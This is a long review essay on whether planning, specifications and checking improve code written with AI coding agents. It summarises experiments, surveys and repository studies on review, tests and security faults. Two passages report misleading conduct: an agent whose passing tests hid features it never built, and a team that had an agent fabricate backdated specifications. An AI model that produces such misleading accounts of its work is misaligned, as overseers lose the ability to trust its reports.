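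The last column of the table shows how well participants judged their own work. Those who wrote nothing first thought their code was much better than it was, and those with the full template thought it was much worse. The average errors of the two groups were about the same size, although Onagh and Nayebi describe the template group as better calibrated. Underrating the code is still the safer mistake when someone is about to use it, because doubt gives them a reason to check it.

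Participants' own ratings of their Python skill and their familiarity with AI did not explain the effect. But all of them had studied requirements, and someone who doesn't know what an invariant is may get little from a template with a space for one. The experiment shows that planning can help people with this training, but not that it can replace the knowledge that helped the better computer science students in Thorgeirsson's experiment.

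A current agent might also need less help. It can run its code, read the rest of the project and, if the user allows it, ask questions. Running the code won't reveal when an office closes, but asking the user or reading another project file might. The effect could therefore be smaller with today's agents. It could also be larger, because they do far more work between prompts and can build more on a wrong guess.

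### Rich and thin specifications without a user

In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) had a small model write solutions to programming problems, another model review them against the problem descriptions, and the small model correct them. Review helped more on the benchmark with more detailed descriptions. On HumanEval+, whose 164 Python problems have descriptions that include examples and data types, it raised the share of correct solutions from 78.0% to 87.8%. On MBPP+, where most of the 378 problems have a one-line description and a single check, the share rose only from 67.5% to 69.8%.

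Miller explains the gap by arguing that a reviewer needs something to judge the code against. This is plausible, and the small model had failed more problems on MBPP+ to begin with, so a lack of room for improvement there doesn't explain the gap. But the two benchmarks also contain different problems and tests, and faults in MBPP+ solutions may be harder to spot. A fairer comparison would give the same models rich and thin versions of the same problems.

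Miller also had the reviewing model add examples, data types and edge cases to the descriptions before it reviewed the code, but this didn't change the score on MBPP+. A model can write plausible details, but it can't be sure which of several reasonable behaviours whoever wrote the problem wanted. This fits the practitioners' argument that the missing information has to come from someone who has it, and Lucchetti and colleagues' finding that students' prompts often failed because they left out a necessary fact.

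Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs*, plan to study the same question with programmers. Their tool, CURRANTE, has three stages. The user starts with a structured description of the problem, which they can edit. A model turns the description into tests, which the user can keep, delete or regenerate. The model then writes a function and runs it against those tests. Specifications may be especially useful at the testing stage, since *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) attributes the advantage of tests written from a specification to the information the specification adds.

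Rosa and colleagues appear to have published only the protocol so far. The results will not show whether specifications improve code, because every participant will go through the same three stages and there is no comparison group without a specification. The protocol defines success as passing all the tests in the suite. If this means the suite that the participant has edited, she could raise her score by deleting a test her code fails.

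Two studies of newer agents come closer to the missing trial, which would compare software written with and without planning. In *Waypoint* (2026), 16 people planned new features for an open-source bookmark manager with Claude Code or Codex. They used a new planning tool for one feature and the agent's own plan mode for the other, so the study had no comparison without planning. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), each participant worked once with a plan mode and once without it, but the agent edited spreadsheets instead of writing software.

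### Projects with written instructions for their agents

Teams can also write instructions once for a whole project and store them alongside the code, where an agent can read them at the start of each session. For example, a team might instruct the agent to use named constants, follow the project's style or run a checking tool before it finishes. Like a specification for a particular feature, these instructions give the agent information it would otherwise have to guess.

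In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined whether projects with such files fared better after adopting coding agents. They reanalysed an existing panel of open-source projects and divided the adopters by whether they had any instructions or other configuration for AI tools in November 2025. For each group, they compared the change after adoption with the change over the same period in similar control projects. For example, if complexity rose by 35% among adopters and by 5% among the controls, this method would attribute roughly 30 percentage points of the rise to the agents.

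Their main comparison covers projects whose first AI tool was an agent.

| Change after adopting an agent | No committed instructions | Committed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Cognitive complexity is an automatic measure of how hard code is to follow, and it rises with features such as nested loops and conditions. It rose about half as much in projects with instructions as in those without, even though the projects with instructions seem to have added more code. If the instructions caused this difference, writing a few pages of text would be one of the easiest ways to improve an agent's results.

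Careful teams could produce the same pattern without the instruction files. A lead developer who reads every change, insists on tests and dislikes clever code might write an instruction file when her project starts using agents, and also reject the agents' messier pull requests. Complexity would rise slowly, but the project might have done just as well without the file. The method controls for fixed differences between projects, but not for differences in how teams respond to agents.

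Projects with instructions had a median of 389 pull requests, compared with 87 for projects without them, and about three times as many stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. They may also have used stronger models, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues could not observe this.

The timing of the instructions is an even bigger problem for the planning view. In the main comparison, only 3.8% of the projects with instructions had committed any before the month they adopted an agent. The rest added them in that month or later, so the study provides little evidence about preparation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that this makes the gap look too small, because some teams write instructions only after their code has got worse. But it could also make the gap look too large, because a team that still cares enough about a project to add instructions months later is probably also still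 tidying its code.

The gap is uncertain, although complexity rose significantly in both groups. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. (The calculation treats the estimates as independent, but they aren't quite, because both groups share the same controls.) When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues added the projects that had used other AI tools before agents, the gap in complexity shrank (54% against 36%) and the gap in warnings almost disappeared (23% against 20%). They present the results as a reason to investigate further and don't claim to have shown that instructions improve code.

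A randomised version of the study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write instruction files for a large group of projects, give them to half the teams at random when they adopt an agent, and follow the code for a year.

### What specifications cost and how they age

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied people who already write specifications for agents. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 266 active public projects and estimated that 82% of the specifications in them described new features.

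Even these enthusiasts mostly skipped specifications for small tasks, bug fixes and one-off scripts. One said that an urgent repair to a live system left no time for the process. A Reddit user warned that anyone who applied it to smaller changes was "going to have a bad time".

The size of a change isn't always a good guide to how much planning it needs, though. One interviewee pointed out that a small change might affect ten other features, and another said that how thorough a specification should be depends on how much harm a failure would do. By that standard, a one-line change to how a payroll system rounds wages deserves a plan, while a new page of holiday photographs may not need one.

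One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for text) and took about twice as long as direct prompting. After months of using specifications, the team said, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". This is a single anonymous report, but it's one of the few that mention a comparison. Most interviewees believed that specifications had made their agents more reliable, but said they couldn't separate this benefit from the improvement in models over the same period.

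Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from making users decide what they want before they delegate. Onagh and Nayebi's experiment left this uncertain too. To test it, Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing three groups on the same tasks. One would write a specification and give it to the agent, another would write one and withhold it, and the third would write none. If the withheld specification helped just as much, users might be able to skip most of the written specification and spend a few minutes thinking carefully instead.

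Code can also differ from its specification. In one example from the study, a specification says that a login session expires after 30 minutes. If the agent builds it to expire after 60, the agent has not followed the specification. If the team later decides that 60 minutes is better and changes only the code, the specification is out of date. An automatic check can detect the mismatch in either case, but somebody has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong. An outdated specification may be worse than none, since a later agent may read it as an instruction and change the code back.

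How quickly this happens depends partly on what people put in the specification. The makers of these tools mostly advise users to describe what the software should do separately from how it should do it. Yet Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 78% of the specifications in public projects contained implementation details, and three quarters of those named things such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. These names may change whenever someone reorganizes the code, even if the software behaves the same. Users have a reason to include them, because an agent may not know about an internal library unless someone mentions it.

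Public projects provide little evidence of how many specifications are out of date. About 81% of the files had only one recorded commit, but this is weak evidence of neglect because many were records of finished changes that nobody needed to update, and the count missed edits made before a file was moved or renamed. Some practitioners avoid outdated specifications by throwing them away once the code is done, but they lose the record of what they had decided.

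### When the agent writes the plan

Most of the specifications described in Agarwal's interviews began as an agent's draft. The user supplied the idea, the agent asked questions and wrote the document, and the user read and corrected it. Several people found that reading the draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided. On this account, reviewing a plan can clarify a person's thinking almost as well as writing one.

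That depends on whether the user reads the draft. Most interviewees who had used these tools but not built one read specifications only in part or asked other agents to review them. One difficulty was that the documents were long and tiring to read. If one agent then writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. In the meeting example, the agent might write "start times must fall within working hours", build the function to match and test that it offers 16:45. The specification, code and tests would be consistent, but the user would still get a meeting that runs past closing time.

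Developers disagree about how much planning to hand over to agents. In the survey for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, 13 answers described agents as suitable for high-level planning and 23 as unsuitable. But developers who won't hand over planning may still use agents to help with it. One who preferred not to use agents for high-level planning said that agents still helped to avoid blind spots, though it took a lot of back-and-forth.

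A plan can also introduce mistakes. Miller tested planning as well as review by having the larger model analyse each HumanEval+ problem before the smaller one wrote the code. The score fell from 78.0% to 75.6%, a loss of only four problems. In some failures, the planning model recommended standard tools that the coding model then did not load. In one case, it corrected a deliberate misspelling that the tests depended on. An agent that ran its code would detect a missing tool at once. No person had reviewed the plans, and they described how to solve the problem rather than what a user wanted, so the result is stronger evidence against unreviewed technical advice than against specifications.

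Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied 18 pairs of students at a Brazilian university who had only a week to build an application with coding agents. The course required at least 100,000 lines of code and a dated specification for each part of the system, written before the code.

Agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications. Students declared only three as handwritten, and the rest had no declared origin. Some students gave detailed instructions for a specification, but one prompt amounted to "you can write the spec". The agents' specifications were longer than the others, and 91% contained acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of those of undeclared origin. A complete specification is therefore poor evidence that anyone has thought about the problem. Only a third of the students who answered a survey felt that the specification was truly theirs, and just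 under half said it described the system they had wanted.

The specifications also had limited influence on the work. Students or their agents revised only 12% of them after starting on the code, and only 39% of the added lines came from commits that pointed to an existing specification. The 39% figure is hard to interpret because three teams padded their projects with generated code that the applications never used. One of those teams linked all its code to a specification, although 99.5% of that code was padding, so a link to a specification doesn't guarantee that code is useful.

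Another team had written no specifications. Shortly before the deadline, a student asked the agent to write some that would appear to date from the start of the project, and the team rewrote the project's history to include them. Pinto and colleagues discovered this only because GitHub had kept a separate record of activity. Researchers who count specifications in public projects face the same risk on a smaller scale, since an apparent plan may be a description written afterwards.

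The tight deadline and the target of 100,000 lines encouraged much of this behaviour, so professionals with more time and no such target would probably plan better. Pinto and colleagues also didn't compare the quality of applications with and without careful specifications. But many agent users would recognise one student's experience. The plan was right, the tests kept passing and the features seemed to be progressing, but nobody had compared the result with the specification, and the agent had never built some of the things it required.

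## The view that checking decides the result

People who emphasize checking would say that the Brazilian student's team skipped the most important step, which is comparing the program with its specification. They argue that generated code will contain faults even when the user is skilled and the plan is careful, so the quality of the finished software depends on how many of those faults someone catches.

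Experiments support part of this argument. People often miss faults that cause no visible error, and tests catch far more faults when whoever writes them knows what the program should do. Surveys suggest that many users check lightly. But a study of 802 developers at one company, where output doubled and human review became less thorough, found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed.

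### How faults get through

In an invented example, a team makes 100 changes with an AI assistant, and 20 of them are faulty. The team's checks catch 60% of the faulty changes, so 8 get through. The team then doubles its output, with the same share of faulty changes. Because it has less time to check each change, it catches only 40% of the faulty ones, and 24 get through.

| | Before | After output doubles |
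|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 40 |
| Faulty changes caught | 12 (60%) | 16 (40%) |
| Faulty changes that get through | 8 | 24 |

Output has doubled, but three times as many faulty changes get through (24 rather than 8). The team may not notice, because it catches more of them than before (16 rather than 12). To let only 8 through, it would have to catch 80% of the faulty changes while checking twice as much code.

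The general formula is:

faulty changes that get through = changes × share faulty × share missed

Halving the share of changes that are faulty therefore helps as much as halving the share of faulty changes that the checks miss. A clearer specification, an easier task, a better model or a more knowledgeable user might make fewer changes faulty. So the arithmetic doesn't prove that checking matters most. Whether it does depends on which share differs more between users and which one they can reduce more easily.

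### What each kind of check can find

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | Crashes, missing features, obviously wrong results | Faults on inputs nobody tries, and many security faults |
| Reading the code | Missing cases, unwanted extra changes, outdated components | Faults in code that looks right or that the reader doesn't understand |
| Writing tests | Wrong results on the chosen inputs, now and after later changes | Cases nobody thought of, and faults that the test's author mistakes for correct behaviour |
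| Review by a colleague | Conflicts with the rest of the system or with what the team wants | Anything the colleague has no time to study |
| Review by a second model | Common mistakes, even in long and tedious code | Misunderstandings that both models share, and requirements nobody has told it |

The function offers 16:45 for an hour-long meeting in an office that closes at 17:00. Running it on a quiet morning won't reveal the fault. Someone reading the code may notice that it checks when a meeting starts but not when it ends. A test will catch the fault only if its author tries a late meeting and knows the right answer. A colleague may remember that the office closes at 17:00. A second model can flag that a meeting could run past closing time, but it can't reliably determine whether that is a problem.

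Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who program with AI, mostly software engineers, and observed 14 developers at work. They found several faults that had not shown up in a working demonstration. In one case, two parts of a system no longer used the same definition of the data they exchanged. In another, a repair had silently disabled the checks on user input. Latif and colleagues report that only people who had set aside time to read the code caught such faults.

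Running the program may also reveal fewer faults than it used to. An agent has often already run the code and fixed what failed, so the remaining faults are more likely to be ones that an ordinary run doesn't expose.

### Can people tell when the code is wrong?

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent produced correct code, sometimes it introduced a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes it introduced one that the checks missed. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed. When the checks missed the fault, participants often missed it too and remained highly confident. Some had tried only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others had seen evidence of it but misread that evidence.

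The researchers chose the faults, so the experiment can't show how many faults people miss in ordinary work. But it suggests that people rely heavily on visible failures to decide when to look closely. Dissanayake and colleagues heard a similar account in earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less isn't always a mistake. Several interviewees did so deliberately when little depended on the result, which saves time if they judge the stakes correctly.

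Some researchers hope to make checking easier by having people review short statements about the code, such as assertions, instead of the code itself. An assertion is a line that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues (2026) showed each of 86 Python programmers ten functions, each with an assertion written by a model. Half the assertions were wrong.

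The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, each listed once. Its incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed when the first list contained a duplicate. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud as they judged such assertions. They often compared each part of the assertion with the function's description, which helps explain how they could miss an error in the logic.

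Explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations lowered accuracy compared with accurate ones, but made programmers more confident than no explanation did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). One of Latif's survey respondents described the same problem in real work. The model had produced a confident-sounding summary of the edge cases the change supposedly handled, and the respondent merged the change after a skim.

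GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and the researchers had removed trivial ones and those with syntax errors. Newer models would probably write fewer wrong assertions, but the remaining wrong ones wouldn't be easier to recognise.

Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may not help much either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-written but did not examine it more thoroughly.

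### Asking the user to confirm examples

People may do better when they judge a concrete example. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder around this idea. If a user asks for a function that accepts two lowercase words joined by an underscore, for example, the tool generates several versions and asks whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, the tool discards every version that accepts it. The user's answer both clarifies the request and tests the code.

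Fifteen programmers each did three short tasks, with a different form of help each time. In each task, the programmer had to find the only correct version of a function among five that a model had produced.

| Help with checking | Correct judgements | Mental load (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Confirm or reject two tests | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Supply the expected results of two tests | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

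Confirming tests clearly improved people's judgement. The improvement from supplying results was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time. Both kinds of help reduced the mental load people reported.

Supplying a result takes more thought than confirming one, and people made more mistakes doing it. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. When the tool showed programmers the list [1, 2, 4, 6] and the answer 0, they all agreed with it. When they had to supply the answer, half said 3. The tool then discarded the correct function because its result didn't match the user's answer. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip a question they are unsure about.

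In one task, both tests that users saw were wrong, and everyone who only had to confirm or reject them rejected both. Kaufman and Murali's programmers did much worse with incorrect assertions. A likely reason is that a test covers one input, while an assertion has to hold for every possible input. The studies also used different problems and people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

TiCoder's tests were unusually useful because the researchers had picked ones that would eliminate one or two of the five versions. In ordinary work, a generated test might eliminate none. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger evaluation with simulated users, in which up to five questions raised the share of correct code by about 46 percentage points. But the simulated users always answered correctly, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to what real users would achieve.

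### Why the source of a test matters

Many people now ask the assistant to write the tests as well as the code. Haeri and Ghelichi, in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, examined whether correctness depends on the number of tests or on the information used to write them. One model wrote small functions from short requests that left out some of the rules. Another model wrote tests, and the first model repaired any code that failed them. Separate tests, hidden from both models, measured whether the final code was correct.

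The main experiment had 48 first drafts, 30 of them faulty. Every set of tests had to judge the same drafts.

| How the model wrote the tests | Faulty drafts caught | Final code correct |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 38% |
| From the short request | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| From the short request, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| From the short request, with an instruction to cover edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
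| From the full specification, one test per rule | 30 of 30 | 100% |

Doubling the number of tests made little difference. Asking the model to plan its tests without the specification didn't help either, and the model caught only 2 of the 30 faulty drafts. It caught 27 when it received the specification as an ordinary paragraph, so the information in the specification mattered much more than the checklist format.

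Tests written without the specification can also reject correct code. For three trickier functions, they wrongly failed 33% of the correct code, while the specification-based tests failed none. One function converted a positive number to the matching spreadsheet column name. The model repeatedly wrote tests that required an error for zero, although the specification didn't require one. An agent that trusts such a test will change code that was already correct.

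The specification-based tests helped less in other conditions. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input from the specification, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty drafts. In a later set of four tasks, the tests missed some faults because the model had chosen the wrong input. For example, one rule required a size of at least 1, and the model tested 0 but not −1, the value that exposed the fault. On eight algorithmic problems with complete instructions, the tests did not help because the first drafts had no faults.

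The tasks probably made specifications look more useful than they usually are, because the researchers wrote requests that left out rules and then tested for those rules. But they found a similar pattern with functions from public software libraries, whose behaviour they had not invented. On one set of these functions, specification-based tests caught 90% of the faults, while the tests prompted for edge cases caught 40%.

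The experiment is as much evidence for planning as for checking. The model that wrote the code was given only the short request, so it got the missing rules from the tests it failed. Someone still had to know those rules and write them down. No users took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would write specifications good enough to produce these results.

### Review by a second model

A second model can read every change, however long or dull, and can be very good at finding faults. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models reviewed benchmark programs, including some in which the researchers had planted faults. The models accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs. But when they had to explain their verdicts, they also rejected 14% to 16% of the correct ones.

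In the invented example, a model this strict would catch nearly all of the first 20 faulty changes, but it would also reject about 13 of the 80 sound ones. Someone would then have to work out which of the 33 rejections were justified. If the team sent them all back to an agent, the agent might break some working code.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than real misunderstandings. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five functions each and one planted fault per function. The share of faults that AI review caught ranged from none to all, depending on how much specialist knowledge the fault required and which family of models reviewed the code. A model can detect from the code alone that a loop stops one step too early, but it can't detect a mistake in an unusual discount calculation without the business's rule.

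A second review helps most when the reviewers miss different faults. Suppose two checks each catch 60% of the 20 faulty changes. If their misses are unrelated, about 3 faulty changes will get past both. If they miss exactly the same ones, 8 will get past and the second check adds nothing. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws in a test of security review, while the agents together found 91%, so different models can miss different faults.

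A human reviewer who starts from a model's review won't necessarily find more faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who were given an automated review reported more issues but found no more of the planted faults than those who worked alone. The paper suggests showing the automated review only after people have submitted their own comments, so that it doesn't steer their attention. Models have improved greatly since then, but a better review could still distract people from the faults it misses.

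*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry. Developers in the study acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should stop having people routinely review agents' code because people can't keep up. Under its proposal, an independent agent would review the code, and a person would step in only when an agent is uncertain or the change is especially risky. The experiments on human judgement give this argument some support, since a hurried person may not be an effective safeguard. But an agent that misunderstands a requirement may not flag it, and the person who knows the requirement would then never see the change.

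### What users say they do

Only 25% of the people in Latif's survey said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. Almost everyone (99%) had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

Survey respondents who said they read code more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a rank correlation of −.53, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The link is fairly strong, but both measures are self-reported. Conscientious people may read carefully and also choose easier tasks or write better requests. People who think of themselves as careful may also forget some of their mistakes. Careless users, however, may never discover some of the bugs they accepted, which would make the true relationship stronger than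 the survey suggests.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, studied 527 written accounts from scientists who write code for their research. Each account described one recent task and how the scientist had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. The scientists relied much more on running the code than on tests or other people.

| Check | Developers in Bangladesh | Scientists |
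|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 73% | 53% |
| Used automated tests | 27% | 3% |
| Had another person review it | 21% | 2% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the developers ticked every method they used, while the scientists described a single task in their own words and may have left things out. Still, tests and outside review seem to be rare among the scientists. This matters because scientists often write programs to find an answer they don't yet know, so they may not notice when a result is wrong.

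The scientists' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they described. Those who trusted the tool or felt able to do the work unaided tended to be more confident.

Studies disagree about whether experienced people check more. In Latif's survey, 10% to 13% of people with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with at least half of those with eight years or more. In *From Prompting to Verification*, about 45% of professional developers said they always checked AI-written code, and the only respondents who said they never did had no programming experience. Less experienced users also tended to send another prompt when something failed, rather than debug the code themselves. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the scientists' methods varied little with experience.

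The difference may come from the survey questions. O'Brien and colleagues recorded what kind of check people used, while respondents to the other two surveys reported how thoroughly or how often they checked. A beginner and an expert may both say they ran the code, even if only the expert tried the inputs most likely to break it. Less experienced scientists also trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more, which could affect how hard they looked for faults.

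Experienced developers take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Many of these steps prevent faults rather than find them, so a study of only the final review misses part of what careful users do. The developers found agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky when the agent also wrote the tests, since every faulty draft in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment passed the simplest tests.

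Cost can also discourage people from rejecting code. One developer in Latif's study doubted some output but accepted it because he had already paid for the tokens. He planned to fix any bugs later.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Most participants (82%) felt they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted modestly towards verifying it. These are impressions rather than measured hours, and engineers can spend a larger share of their time on checking while giving each change less attention.

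### When output doubled and reversals didn't

Records from code repositories suggest that people now review code less thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote just over a third as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024. The rate for other code had also fallen by more than half. Fewer comments don't prove that people read less carefully, since they may have found less to criticise.

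If checking decides quality, less thorough review should lead to worse software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) were able to test this in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief called in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer's monthly output had risen from 21 pull requests to 44. The company's total output had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

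| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These conditions closely resemble the invented example, in which the share of all changes that are faulty and get through rises from 8% to 12%. If developers had reversed a constant fraction of those faulty changes, the share of all changes that were reversed would have risen by half, but at the company it fell slightly. Developers also didn't follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. These results are good evidence against a sudden, obvious collapse in quality.

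Reversals are a narrow measure, however. A faulty change is reversed only if someone notices the problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Counting reversals therefore misses a wrong calculation that a developer corrects in a new pull request, a fault that customers put up with, and one that nobody has found yet. Teams also sometimes reverse sound changes, for example because they released a feature too early.

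The number of faulty changes can also grow while their share stays the same. If the team in the invented example had kept catching 60% of faulty changes after doubling its output, 16 would have got through instead of 8. The share would still be 8%, but people using the software would encounter twice as many faults. At the company, reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs.

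Bug fixes rose faster than total output, to about 2.6 times their earlier level. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old problems, or they may have been repairing new ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no records linking the fixes to the faults. They also identified bug fixes partly from pull request titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do, and this could have affected the count.

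Several things could have kept the reversal rate steady. Automated review may have caught the faults that human reviewers no longer did. The code may have contained fewer faults because models, and developers' use of them, had improved. Or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much, since about half of pull requests received approval without a written comment both before and after the change. The company introduced automated review for everyone at around the same time, so its records can't show how many faults automated review caught or how many human reviewers would have found.

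## Can users catch security faults they did not think to ask about?

A count of reversed changes includes only the faults that somebody noticed, and a security fault can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a sports club uses an assistant to build a members' website. The login accepts the right password, rejects a wrong one and sends a reset email when someone forgets. But the program saves every password as plain text, so anyone who got the database could read them all and try them on members' email accounts. Although the login would look the same to anyone using it, a safer program would save only a salted hash, the result of a one-way calculation that is very hard to reverse.

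Security is therefore a hard test for the views on skill and checking. If knowledge helps, experienced developers should write safer code because they know how logins go wrong. If checking decides the result, careful users should catch the fault, but they would have to think of looking at what the database contains, because trying the login won't reveal it.

In recent experiments, AI has made little overall difference to the security of people's code, and people have tended to overrate how secure their code was with or without AI. More experienced programmers did slightly better in one of these experiments. In public projects, code written almost entirely by agents sets off more security warnings, but those projects may differ in other ways.

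### Less secure code and more confidence

The best-known experiment, and one of the oldest, is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In it, 47 students and professionals worked on five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, such as encrypting a piece of text. Some of them could use an assistant that ran on Codex, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

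In Perry and colleagues' study, participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts, for example by rephrasing them, wrote code with fewer security faults. The researchers did not assign these habits, and participants with security experience were also less inclined to trust and copy the assistant's output, so their knowledge may explain both the habits and the safer code.

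Other early experiments did not find the same harm. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2023), 25 people wrote two programs in C. Using Copilot was associated with safer code on the harder problem and made no difference on the easier one. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) cites another experiment, in which AI helped novices write slightly more functional code without making it less secure. It attributes much of the disagreement between studies to inconsistent methods. For example, in one large comparison of human and AI code, the models started from function outlines taken from the finished human code, so their task was arguably different from the humans' task.

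Perry's experiment used Codex, which is long obsolete, so it is weak evidence about the security of code written with current tools. Its finding about users' confidence could still hold, because better models write more convincing code. Newer experiments have tested that finding too.

### No fully secure program, with or without Copilot

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied how developers use security programming interfaces, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption. They recruited 44 professional developers from a freelancing site. Each did one Java task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and a different one without AI. The researchers randomised which task each developer did with Copilot and the order of the two tasks.

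In the easier task, developers had to set up an encrypted connection to a server. In the harder one, they had to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission. The researchers told everyone they would judge the code on security as well as correctness. Two reviewers then searched each program by hand for known mistakes, because the automatic tools they had considered missed too many.

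| Task | Copilot | Working programs | Developers who thought theirs was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | No | 22 of 22 | 77% |
| Encrypted connection | Yes | 22 of 22 | 64% |
| Gmail access | No | 10 of 22 | 64% |
| Gmail access | Yes | 20 of 22 | 77% |

None of the programs was fully secure. In the easier task, every program left out the hostname check, which confirms that a server's certificate (its digital proof of identity) belongs to the server the program meant to reach. Without this check, an attacker with a certificate for some other server could intercept the connection. In addition, 18 of the 22 programs written with Copilot and 19 of the 22 written without it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version. In the harder task, every program the reviewers examined lacked the same three protections.

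A single omission was enough to fail a program, and when everyone fails, the overall result can't show whether some people did better than others. Counts of individual mistakes are more informative. A few kinds of mistake were slightly less common with Copilot, but the differences were not significant.

Confidence was high in both conditions, and Copilot had no significant effect on it. In the harder task, developers with Copilot were somewhat more confident, but twice as many of them had a working program. Some may have assumed that their program was safe because it worked. In this experiment, overconfidence was common even among people who had used no AI.

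### Programming experience helps a little

A larger experiment could better detect differences between users. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, write part of a website where people can register, log in and keep a list of links. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. Everyone was instructed to pay attention to security.

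Reviewers checked the 138 working programs for five kinds of fault.

| Fault | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection (text that a user types can alter a database command) | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (text that a user types can run as code in another visitor's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Weak checks on input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
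| Request forgery (another website can send requests in a user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

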